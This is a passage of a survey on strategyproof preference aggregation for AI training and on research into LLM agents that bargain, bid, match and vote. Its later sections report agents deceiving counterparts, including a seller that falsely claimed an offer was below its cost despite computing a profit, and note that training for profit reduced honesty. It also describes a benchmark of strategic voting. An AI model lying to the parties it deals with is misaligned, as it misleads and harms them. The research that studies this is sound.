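With honest reports, the median weights give values of 0.3 for y, −0.2 for x and 0 for z, so the hospital chooses y. If the pharmacy claims to dislike receiving copies, the value of y falls to −0.6 and the hospital chooses z, the pharmacy's favourite. The lie works because the assistant can't send a copy of an answer it refuses to give. If it could, it would refuse and send a copy under the honest medians, and the pharmacy would have no reason to lie.

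Even when features are independent, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy labels. An estimate may have the wrong sign, and a labeller can make this less likely by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with high probability, a labeller can gain at most an amount proportional to

κ√(d/n),

ignoring logarithmic terms, where d is the number of features. Four times as many comparisons per labeller therefore halve the bound. The factor κ is smaller when a labeller's comparisons are informative about everything the system might learn to do. Comparisons that are informative only about the best behaviour are not enough, because a liar may be trying to bring about a different one.

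The remaining incentive to exaggerate is fairly harmless. If a labeller has a dominant strategy under this method, it keeps the true sign of every weight, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their welfare guarantee then still holds. According to that guarantee, the average value falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n),

again ignoring logarithmic terms. Here κ* is smaller when the comparisons are informative about the best behaviour. The first term shrinks as more labellers take part, but the second grows, so a developer who doubles the number of labellers needs about four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term the same.

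The first term depends on the median weight approaching the average weight as the number of labellers grows. The proof assumes this for a wide class of populations, but it fails when preferences are lopsided. Suppose two-thirds of labellers have a weight of 1 for detail and one-third have a weight of −5. The median is 1, so the system gives as much detail as it can, which has an average value of −1. Giving as little as possible would have an average value of 1. Adding more labellers from the same population does not close this gap, because the method does not account for how strongly the minority feels.

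### A vote on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume linear values, but they start from what the system does when people use it. For each query, the system chooses between two answers. The system's *impact vector* is the average, over all queries, of (p − 1/2) times the difference between the two answers' features, where p is the probability that the system picks the first answer.

Suppose two queries are equally common. In the first, the two answers differ by 1 in detail and the system picks the more detailed one 90% of the time. In the second, one answer has 1 more detail and 1 less caution, and the system picks it 30% of the time. The impact vector is

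½ × 0.4 × (1, 0) + ½ × (−0.2) × (1, −1) = (0.1, 0.1).

A person with a weight of 3 for detail and 1 for caution gains 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 over a system that chooses at random. Two systems with the same impact vector are equally good for every person, even if they answer individual queries differently. Choosing a system therefore reduces to choosing a point from a convex set, which is much simpler than choosing the settings of a neural network.

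Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a method is strategyproof if and only if, for each person, the other people's reports determine a menu of impact vectors and the method always picks that person's favourite from it. This condition doesn't provide a way to build such menus, and finding an explicit description of all strategyproof methods is a long-standing open problem.

One way to satisfy the condition is to hold a separate vote on each query. The developer uses each person's reported weights only to work out which of the two answers they would choose. It then combines these votes by any rule under which an extra vote never makes an answer less likely and a unanimous choice always wins. Doubling all of one's weights changes no votes, so exaggeration has no effect. A false vote can only make the answer that person considers worse more likely on that query, and it affects no other query.

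Majority rule on each query meets these conditions without making anyone a dictator. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that people can rank outcomes in any order, because here what a person wants on one query does not depend on how the system answers another. The result also requires that each query have only two answers, whereas a chatbot chooses among an enormous number of replies. With three or more answers, each with its own feature, labellers can hold any ranking of them even on a single query, as in the proof of the 1/k limit.

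Random dictatorship is another method of this kind. The developer could train a separate model for each person and draw one at random for each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each person the same expected welfare as this random draw, either exactly or as closely as desired. For example, if two of three people want one answer and the third wants another, a single model can match the draw by giving the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time.

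Kleine Buening and colleagues deal with the errors a developer makes when inferring weights from labels, while Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the developer already has the reported weights. Both methods make exaggeration useless by ignoring strength of preference, and both require that each part of the decision can be settled without affecting the others. The vote on each query seems easier to justify for a system that actually chooses between two options, such as two patients waiting for a kidney, because it does not require the features to vary independently.

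### What random dictatorship costs on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from four sets of real choices between two options. They then calculated how much total welfare random dictatorship would lose compared with the best possible system. The average majority margin in the table is the share of people who prefer the more popular answer minus the share who prefer the other, averaged over all queries.

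| Choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Which recipient should get donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident | 0.41 | 41.8% |

Random dictatorship loses less welfare when people agree more, because the person drawn is then more likely to share the majority's view. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features counted in a candidate's favour but differed over how much they counted. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data would be worse off under random dictatorship than with a system that chose at random, but this was also true of ordinary RLHF and the system with the highest total welfare. When people's choices were consistent, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly in all four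 data sets.

In theory, the loss can be much larger. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total. This is consistent with its guarantee of 1/k when no values are negative, because the two results use different zero points. Suppose that, compared with a coin toss, one answer is worth 10 to one person and −1 to each of nine others, and the other answer has the opposite values. The first answer has the best total, 1, but random dictatorship picks it only 10% of the time and averages −0.8. If each person's worse answer counts as 0 instead, the totals are 20 and 18, and random dictatorship averages 18.2, or 91% of the best.

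The percentages in the table measure how much people lose by being honest, not how often they lie, because Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the recorded choices as honest. Neither they nor Kleine Buening and colleagues document a labeller misreporting strategically in a deployed system. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might misreport to promote narratives they favour, and support this with constructed examples. They also describe work by researchers who assume that some fraction of the labels is corrupt and try to limit the damage. This approach doesn't require a theory of who would gain from lying, but a developer still has to judge how many false labels to expect.

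### Paying labellers to be honest

Payments could discourage lies while still taking strength of preference into account. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several such schemes from 2024, including one by Haoran Sun and co-authors for training a language model on several parties' reward models. Many of these schemes extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each party for its effect on the others.

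In the earlier example with answers a and b, labeller 1 cared only about detail and labeller 2 only about caution. If both are honest, the system chooses a and labeller 1 pays nothing, because labeller 2 would have chosen a as well. If labeller 1 lies to obtain b, labeller 2 loses 0.5, so labeller 1 has to pay 0.5 for an improvement worth 0.25 and no longer gains by lying.

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. The mechanism needs values in money, but labels show only how consistently a person chooses. Labellers also normally expect to be paid for their work, not to pay for influence on the result. If they do pay, richer people can afford to report higher values. Payments suit advertisers better, since they already buy influence over what people see. Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken applied their 2024 scheme to online advertising.

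A developer could also reward labellers with influence. In 2024, Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan proposed a method that collects labels over time and gives more weight to labellers who prove accurate. This makes sense if the labellers are judging a fact, such as whether a dose is correct. It does not help when the ward and the pharmacy disagree about how cautious the assistant should be, because neither is inaccurate.

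### Bargaining rules for training

Maximising the value to the worst-off labeller resembles the egalitarian bargaining rule, but it has no disagreement point from which to measure gains. Comparisons between answers cannot provide one because they show only differences in value. In the earlier MaxMin-RLHF example, honest reports led to answer a. If the developer subtracts 0.5 from the detail score of every answer, no labeller's choices change, but the worst-off labeller now gets 0 from a and 0.125 from b, so honest reports lead to b.

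The developer can set the zero point for measuring each person's gains at what that person would get from a system that chooses at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum, for example that nobody does worse than under random choice. The guarantee is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so people have a reason to look worse off than they are.

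Suppose the system can set detail and caution anywhere between −1 and 1. Person 1 has a weight of −1 for detail and 1.5 for caution, and person 2 has weights of 3 for detail and 1 for caution.

| | Detail | Caution | Person 1's true gain | Person 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Person 1 claims a weight of 0.2 for caution | 0.2 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Person 1 understates how much they gain from caution. They then appear to need protection, so the system compensates them by giving less detail. The same kind of lie worked for people dividing objects under the egalitarian rule.

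Labels may not provide enough information to find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) prove that if a mediator knows only the direction in which each party would most like to move from any proposal, no procedure can find either solution in every standard bargaining problem.

In their example, two parties choose a number x between 0 and 1. Party 1 wants 0 and party 2 wants 1. Party 1's cost is x², party 2's is (1 − x)², and disagreement costs each of them 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both choose x = 0.5. If party 1's cost is x⁴ instead, the rules choose about 0.60 and 0.62 respectively. Party 1 still wants to move towards 0 from every point, so the mediator cannot distinguish the two cases.

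If labellers always mark the answer they prefer, however small the difference, a developer cannot tell how strong their preferences are. It could ask them to compare lotteries between answers, or infer strength from how consistently they choose, but either approach lets labellers exaggerate. Gupta and colleagues mention exaggerated utilities and errors in turning comparisons into numbers during RLHF as sources of the distortions that affect the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

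They propose an alternative that uses only each party's preferred direction and ideal outcome. At each step, the mediator combines the preferred directions, giving more weight to parties whose ideal is further away, and moves the proposal accordingly. In the example, the proposal settles at 0.5 whether party 1's cost is x² or x⁴, so exaggerating the cost does not change the outcome.

But a party can still lie about its ideal. When the options are points on a line, the procedure chooses the average of the reported ideals, so a party can pull the result its way by exaggerating, as the hospital departments could when the hospital averaged their reports.

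Gupta and colleagues reject a simpler version that gives every party's direction equal weight, because with two opposed parties the proposal stays wherever it starts. With an odd number of parties on a line, the proposal settles at the median of their ideal points, so no party can gain by lying. With two parties, the starting point works like one of Moulin's phantom voters. The result may favour one side, as Gupta and colleagues object, but neither side can improve it by misreporting.

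## AI agents as the parties that report, 2025–2026

In December 2025, about seventy people at Anthropic told AI agents what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, and let the agents bargain for them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Such an agent knows its owner's true limit and chooses what to tell the other side, so it can misreport even if the owner never asked it to.

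### Haggling over groceries

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents haggled over ten cheap goods such as rice, soap and bottled water. Both agents in a pair ran on the same language model. The buyer had a maximum acceptable price and the seller a minimum, each equal to the price available on the open market, so an agent that lied about its limit was misstating its outside option. In each of up to six rounds, both agents simultaneously sent a message and a price. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's, and got nothing otherwise.

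The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit: both agents, neither, only the seller or only the buyer. They ran 80 negotiations per condition for each of five models. GPT-5.2, one of the five, then judged every negotiation except those in which both agents knew the other's limit, using the conversation and the true limits. If only one agent knew the other's limit, GPT-5.2 rated how honest that agent had been about its own. If neither knew, it rated both agents. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means claims that are misleading but technically true, 2 means silence without deception, and 4 means full help even against the agent's own interest.

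The table covers the two conditions in which only one agent knew both limits. The shares are averages of the gain available from trade.

| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's honesty | Informed buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 29% | 1.02 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28% | 1.01 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 33% | 1.16 | 37% |
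| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 41% | 1.26 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 42% | 1.23 | 35% |

Most of the deception fell short of outright lying. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller, for example, called $1.95 a fair price when its true limit was $1.29. But some was blatant, as when a Claude Opus 4.7 seller overstated its lowest acceptable price by about $1. When neither agent knew the other's limit, sellers were less honest than buyers in every model, with honesty scores of 0.96 to 1.35 for sellers and 1.45 to 1.81 for buyers.

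The informed agents also got less than half of the gain in every case, whereas bargaining theory predicts they should get most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed agents moved towards extreme opening prices set by the uninformed side. Suppose a rice seller's limit is $1.80 and the buyer's is $2.50. If both know this, the seller might open at $2.50 and the buyer at $1.80. If they meet halfway, they trade at $2.15 and gain $0.35 each. A buyer who knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 might open at $1.30. If the seller still opens at $2.50, meeting halfway gives a price of $1.90, which leaves the seller with only $0.10 of the $0.70 available.

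So the misleading claims did not give the informed agents an advantage, but they may still have helped. The experiment did not test informed agents that had to be honest, and an honest seller in the example might have done even worse than $1.90.

The agents reached a deal in at least 97.5% of negotiations in every condition. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out, because every seller's limit was below every buyer's. For rice, sellers' limits ranged from $1.20 to $2.10 and buyers' from $2.10 to $3.00, so a posted price of $2.10 would have produced every trade, given nobody a reason to lie, and split the gains equally on average. Because a deal was almost certain, a lie could mainly change the price.

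### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with two different algorithms, using the agent's share of the gain as its reward. They trained only the buyer in some runs and only the seller in others, each against an untrained copy of the same model.

| Trained agent | Shift in price, as a share of the gain available | Change in honesty score |
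|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0.45 lower | −0.35 |
| Seller | 0.35 to 0.47 higher | down by as much as 0.72 |

The reward did not mention deception, so the drop in honesty was a by-product of training for profit. It is less clear that the deception produced the profit. In a conversation the paper reproduces from a related run, the trained agent's messages are almost the same bland pleasantries as before, and only its prices are more aggressive. With one of the two algorithms, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on the deals they accepted, and a seller can exploit such buyers without lying.

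When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an equal split, and more negotiations ended without a deal. The seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 to 0.43 when neither side knew the other's limit. When only one side did, the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available.

### When the true values are public

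A designer who wants to stop agents from lying about their private values might verify those values and disclose them to everyone. Erdogan and colleagues in effect tested this by giving agents true information about each other. They used ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and told every agent to maximise its own gain.

In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without talking. The rule ranked the buyers' prices from highest to lowest and the sellers' from lowest to highest, and matched them in that order. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. A seller could ask for more than its cost but not less, and a buyer could offer less than its value but not more. The table gives the share of the possible gain that the agents achieved.

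| Model | Agents know the order of values and costs | Agents know the exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact information lowered the total for nine of the ten models, because sellers asked for higher markups and most buyers offered less. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and it costs the seller 30. If the seller asks 40 and the buyer offers 60, they trade. If each learns the other's figure and tries to take most of the gain, the seller might ask 65 and the buyer offer 45, so they don't trade and lose the gain of 50. Two parties who exaggerate their outside options fail to agree in the same way. The losses were largest where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a big gain, because both sides had more room to overreach.

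Verification worked better when the agents did not have to set the terms themselves. In a separate experiment, two agents exchanged goods that each valued differently. A third copy of the same model acted as mediator and proposed the trade with the highest total gain, which both agents could accept or reject. For all four models Erdogan and colleagues tested, the mediator came close to the maximum total gain when it had exact values, whereas agents that negotiated directly did better when they knew only each other's rankings. But the researchers gave the mediator those values, and the agents could have lied if it had asked them instead.

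Exact values can also help agents that negotiate directly, if good trades are hard to find. With ten kinds of goods, GPT-5.1's total gain rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum when agents learned exact values instead of rankings. With only two kinds, it fell from 97.2% to 88.4%.

### A false cost claim

Erdogan and colleagues also had a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price for one item. The agents knew that the seller's cost and the buyer's value could each be anywhere from 20 to 100, so the ranges overlapped, unlike the grocery ranges. In one conversation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of 26.6, and neither knew the other's figure. The seller asked for 45, and the buyer raised its offer from 23.3 to 25. The seller replied that 25 was below its cost, although it had just calculated in its private reasoning that 25 would give it a profit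 of 2.6 and added that it "should push higher".

In its reasoning, the buyer then accepted the claim as true and estimated the seller's cost at somewhat above 25. It offered 26 and said it would otherwise walk away. The seller again claimed that the offer was below its cost and rejected it, although it was replying to the last message and would get nothing without a deal. Accepting would have given the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6.

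The opening demand is close to the equilibrium price in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-price model. Scaled to a range of 20 to 100, a seller in that model with a cost of 22.4 asks for 41.6, and trade fails whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by less than 20. But the model's seller commits to one price in advance, while the seller here could see a profitable offer and had nothing left to gain by refusing it.

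Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example does not establish deceptive intent or show that the false claim persuaded the buyer. A single case also can't show how often agents make such claims. False statements can also be mistakes. Across 180 negotiations with limited information, Claude Sonnet 5 buyers and sellers tried 13 times to accept a deal that would have lost them money, and in 11 of these cases the model's written reasoning was in favor of rejecting it.

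Whether information helps an agent depends on the order of moves. When a negotiation has only two messages, the first agent makes an offer and the second can only accept or reject it. In this setting, telling a seller the buyer's exact value raised the seller's average gain in all ten models when the seller moved first. When the buyer moved first, the information had no effect or reduced the gain in nine of the ten. In the grocery experiment, the agents made offers simultaneously, so the informed agent could not make a final offer. That may explain why its knowledge did not help it there, whether or not it lied.

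### Hidden demand and announced patience

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a buyer whose private information affects both the quantity traded and the price. A shop buys stock from a supplier and resells it at 60 a unit. Each unit costs the supplier 30. Average demand is either 80 or 40 units, with equal probability, and only the shop knows which. The shop and supplier agents negotiate a quantity and a total payment over up to ten rounds. The study covers 9,840 negotiations and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

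A shop with high demand may want to claim low demand, because a supplier that believes it will expect a less valuable deal and may accept a smaller payment. But the shop then also gets less stock. With the study's figures, the best quantity is 80 units if demand is high, for a joint gain of about 2,161, and 40 units if it is low, for a joint gain of about 961. Suppose the supplier believes whatever the shop claims, and the shop gets the same percentage of the apparent gain either way.

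| Shop's percentage of the gain | Profit if it admits high demand | Profit if it claims low demand |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,080 | 720 |
| 20% | 432 | 432 |
| 10% | 216 | 335 |

The lie is therefore profitable only when the shop's bargaining position is so weak that it would get less than about 20% of the gain. When both agents ran on the same model, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. At those averages, an agent that reported its demand honestly might simply have been maximising its profit.

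Liang and Xu also found a way for the agent's owner to misreport. The prompt gave both agents a discount factor for each side, which states how much of a deal's value remains if agreement comes one round later. In the standard theory of alternating offers, if the buyer moves first, its share is

(1 − δₛ) / (1 − δ_bδₛ),

where δ_b is the buyer's discount factor and δₛ the seller's. If both are 0.9, the buyer gets 53%. If the buyer's is only 0.4, it gets 16%. Since a round between AI agents takes seconds, the figure in the prompt need not match what delay really costs the owner, and a firm in a hurry could instruct its agent to act as if it were patient.

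These announced figures accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the study's design could explain. An impatient firm might gain less from this in practice, because both agents in the experiment received the figures as facts. A real counterpart would have to infer them from behaviour, as it would with a party that pretends not to mind risk.

### Rankings submitted to a matching rule

Rules that assign applicants to jobs or schools use reported rankings, as voting rules do, but give each applicant a separate outcome. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested several of these rules on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

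Under *deferred acceptance*, applicants apply to companies in the order they ranked them. Each company holds the best applicant so far and drops that applicant if a better one applies. Ranking companies honestly is always an applicant's best strategy. The *Boston mechanism*, named after the city's former school-admissions system, works the same way except that every acceptance is final.

*Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, or EADA, is meant to remove some waste. Sometimes a company rejects one applicant because it is holding another, and later drops the second as well, so the second applicant has blocked the first without benefiting. EADA strikes that company from the second applicant's list and runs the procedure again.

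Suppose three applicants apply to four companies with one job each. Company A prefers applicant 1, then 3, then 2. Company B prefers applicant 2, then 1, then 3. Applicant 1 truly ranks the companies B, D, A, C. Applicant 2 truly ranks them A, B, C, D, and applicant 3 truly ranks them A, C, B, D.

| Rule and reports | Applicant 1 gets | Applicant 2 gets | Applicant 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, all honest | B | C | A |
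| Boston, applicant 2 ranks B first | D | B | A |
| Deferred acceptance or EADA, all honest | D | B | A |
| Deferred acceptance, applicant 1 ranks A above D | A | B | C |
| EADA, applicant 1 ranks A above D | B | A | C |

Under Boston, applicant 2 applies to A first and is rejected, and by the time it applies to B, that job is filled. It does better by applying to B first. The successful lie under EADA is much less obvious. Applicant 1 pretends to prefer A to D, which pushes applicant 3 out of A. Applicant 3 now counts as having blocked applicant 2 without benefiting, so the rule removes A from applicant 3's list, and applicants 1 and 2 both get their first choices. If applicant 2 had ranked B first, the same lie would have backfired, leaving applicant 1 with A instead of D.

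Hoshino and colleagues gave each agent full information about everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easiest to find. They used markets with five applicants and five places, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, rule, set of preferences and market description. The agents were substantially more honest than people under both deferred acceptance and EADA. In earlier experiments, 45–55% of human subjects had reported honestly under deferred acceptance and 65–70% under EADA. Hoshino and colleagues had expected the agents to calculate better than people, and so to be more honest than people under deferred acceptance but less honest under EADA.

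This does not show that the agents passed up many profitable lies, because an applicant could gain by lying under EADA in only two of the five sets of preferences. The results for *top trading cycles*, a rule that lets applicants trade their priorities at companies with each other, are more revealing. The rule is strategyproof, and honest reports always produce an outcome that cannot be improved for one applicant without harming another. In some of the labour-market settings, fewer than half of the trials reached such an outcome. In most of those trials, therefore, at least one agent must have submitted a false ranking, although no lie could have helped it.

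The agents did far better when they took turns in a random order, each picking from what was left. Like top trading cycles, this rule is strategyproof, and at least 99% of its outcomes were efficient in every setting. The difference suggests that the agents gave false rankings under top trading cycles because that complicated rule confused them.

### An exact test for false ballots

A test of strategic voting needs to separate false ballots that help the voter from those cast in confusion. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that does this. A model receives its true ranking, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-break, and then submits a ballot. With at most five options, there are no more than 120 possible rankings, or 32 sets of options to approve, so a program can work out the winner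 for every possible ballot and list all those that give the model a better result than an honest ballot.

In the earlier Borda example, voter 1 has the true ranking ABCD and faces the ballots BACD and CBAD. If ties are broken alphabetically, five of the 24 possible ballots elect A: ADCB, ACDB, ADBC, ACBD and DACB. A model in voter 1's position succeeds if it submits any of these, whatever explanation it gives.

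The benchmark contains 600 elections under five voting rules. In half of them, some false ballot gives the voter a better result than an honest one, and in the other half none does. A model that lies only when it gains will submit false ballots only in the first half, while one that lies out of habit or confusion will do so in both. Different prompts call for an honest vote, call for the best possible result, stress the civic importance of honesty, or cast the model as an expert in voting theory.

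The paper reports only baselines, with no results for language models. In elections where a voter can benefit from lying, a random ballot succeeds 22% of the time on average.

| Rule | Chance that a random ballot succeeds |
|---|---|
| Borda | 12.8% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Instant runoff | 29.9% |

Random ballots do best under instant runoff and worst under Borda, whereas Holliday and colleagues' neural networks did better under Borda than under instant runoff. The two results are compatible, because the networks had limited information and had to recognise when a lie would work, while these figures cover only elections where some lie works.

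The benchmark's measure of needless lying requires more caution because it counts every ballot that differs from the honest one in an election where no lie would help the voter. A plurality voter who keeps the true favourite first but swaps the fourth and fifth options counts as misreporting, even though plurality uses only first choices. For approval voting, the benchmark defines the honest ballot as one approving the top half of the voter's ranking, rounded up, so a voter who approves only a favourite out of three options also counts as dishonest.

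### Calculation or imitation

Agents may mislead because they have worked out that it pays, or because haggling in their training text usually involves bluffing. Some evidence points to calculation. The Claude Sonnet 5 seller computed its profit before denying it, and agents in the auctions exaggerated more when they knew how much they could gain. In the exchange of goods, exact information also made GPT-6 Sol more likely to answer an offer with one that was better for itself but worse in total. Such counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation in markets that gave the second mover more scope for them.

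Other behaviour looks more like habit than calculation. The seller with a cost of 22.4 kept bluffing when only acceptance could earn it anything. In another negotiation, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share from 27% to 93%. The other agent had the exact figures and objected. A calculating agent would have little reason to tell a lie that the listener can check. The grocery experiment does not settle whether the agents lie out of habit, because its informed agents had a reason to mislead in every negotiation. A version with a posted price would help, since an agent that still lied about its limit could not be doing it for profit.

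The prompts also encourage agents to bluff. The grocery agents received roles such as a budget-conscious shopper who wants a good deal and a market vendor who wants a modest profit. Erdogan and colleagues told their trading agents to pursue only their own utility and described statements as "voluntary and unverified". An agent that bluffs under such instructions may be doing what its owner would want. These experiments compared models and levels of information, so they do not show how much an instruction to be honest would affect bluffing.

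Newer models are not consistently better or worse. In the grocery experiment, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 had the same average honesty score, about 1.36, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest, 1.11. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining experiment, exact information made GPT-5.1's outcomes less balanced and GPT-6 Sol's more balanced. Simple errors seem to become rarer as models improve. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest in none. Results that depend on such errors, like that of the seller that learned to charge more than the buyer's limit, may not carry over to stronger models.

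The measures of honesty for the matching and bargaining agents are too different to compare, although the matching agents appear more honest. Hoshino and colleagues checked whether a submitted list matched the true one exactly, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a model rate the tone and content of a conversation. The matching agents also had no private information, made one report and could not talk. The auctions are the closest bargaining counterpart, since each agent also submits one report without talking. In those auctions, every model's sellers asked for more than their costs. But a seller in an auction almost always gains by asking for slightly more than its cost, whereas a false ranking never benefits an agent under three of the five matching rules.
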